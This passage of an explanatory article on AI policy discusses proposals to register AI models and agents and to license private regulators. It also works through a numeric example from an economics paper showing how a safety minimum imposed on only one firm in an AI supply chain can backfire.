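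Registration would cost developers little and would help the government regulate foreign companies, because their customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. A great many businesses would have the small duty of checking the register, though software could probably do this automatically. The government would still depend on the developer's own tests, but it would penalize false or incomplete answers.

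Open-weight models are harder to include in a register, because a company that downloads one may never deal with a seller. Hadfield leaves open whether such a company should have to check the register before using the model internally, and notes that open models were then too small to qualify. That may no longer be true, because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents that act in markets, so that anyone dealing with an agent could find the person or company legally responsible for it. Registration would suit agents that sign contracts, because the other party could refuse to deal with an unregistered one. It would have done little to stop the July attack, because a victim has no chance to check the register before an intruder breaks in.

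Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose licensing private regulators to supply the missing expertise. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum level of bias in hiring tools, and competing private regulators would work out how to achieve it. AI companies would choose their regulator, so regulators might compete by being lenient. The government would therefore have to revoke the licence of any private regulator that failed to achieve the outcome, which would require measuring the outcome reliably.

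### What economic models suggest

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines how a safety rule changes the behaviour of companies it does not cover. In the paper's analysis, a developer chooses how safe to make a general-purpose model. A specialist, such as the software firm, then adapts the model and may make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which in the simplest version of the analysis rises with the safety of the finished product.

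Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of safety brings in 4, which the companies split equally, and that adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Each company earns 2 per unit, so it stops at one unit, because adding more would cost it more than it earns. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 2. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets minimum levels.

| Minimum level | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
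|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the specialist's product | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.1 for the developer's model | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.2 |
| 1.1 for the model and 2.2 for the product | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 even if the model has no safety, so it saves its own money, and the product becomes less safe than it would be without regulation. In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without a rule, because each can rely on the other's contribution. A strict minimum for the specialist alone could also achieve 2.2, but it would leave the specialist with almost no profit.

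*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies consumers' gains rather than safety. It finds that policies which make downstream firms compete on quality always help consumers, but also raise the model provider's profits and lower those of the downstream firms.

Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In practice, a software firm cannot retrain a hosted model and a developer cannot set an employer's cut-off, which is another reason to give duties to both. Laufer and colleagues also assume strict penalties for anyone who breaks the rule. If nobody enforced the specialist's minimum, the results in the second row would match those in the first, and the rule would have no effect. If the regulator could enforce only the developer's half of the combined rule, safety would still reach 2.1.
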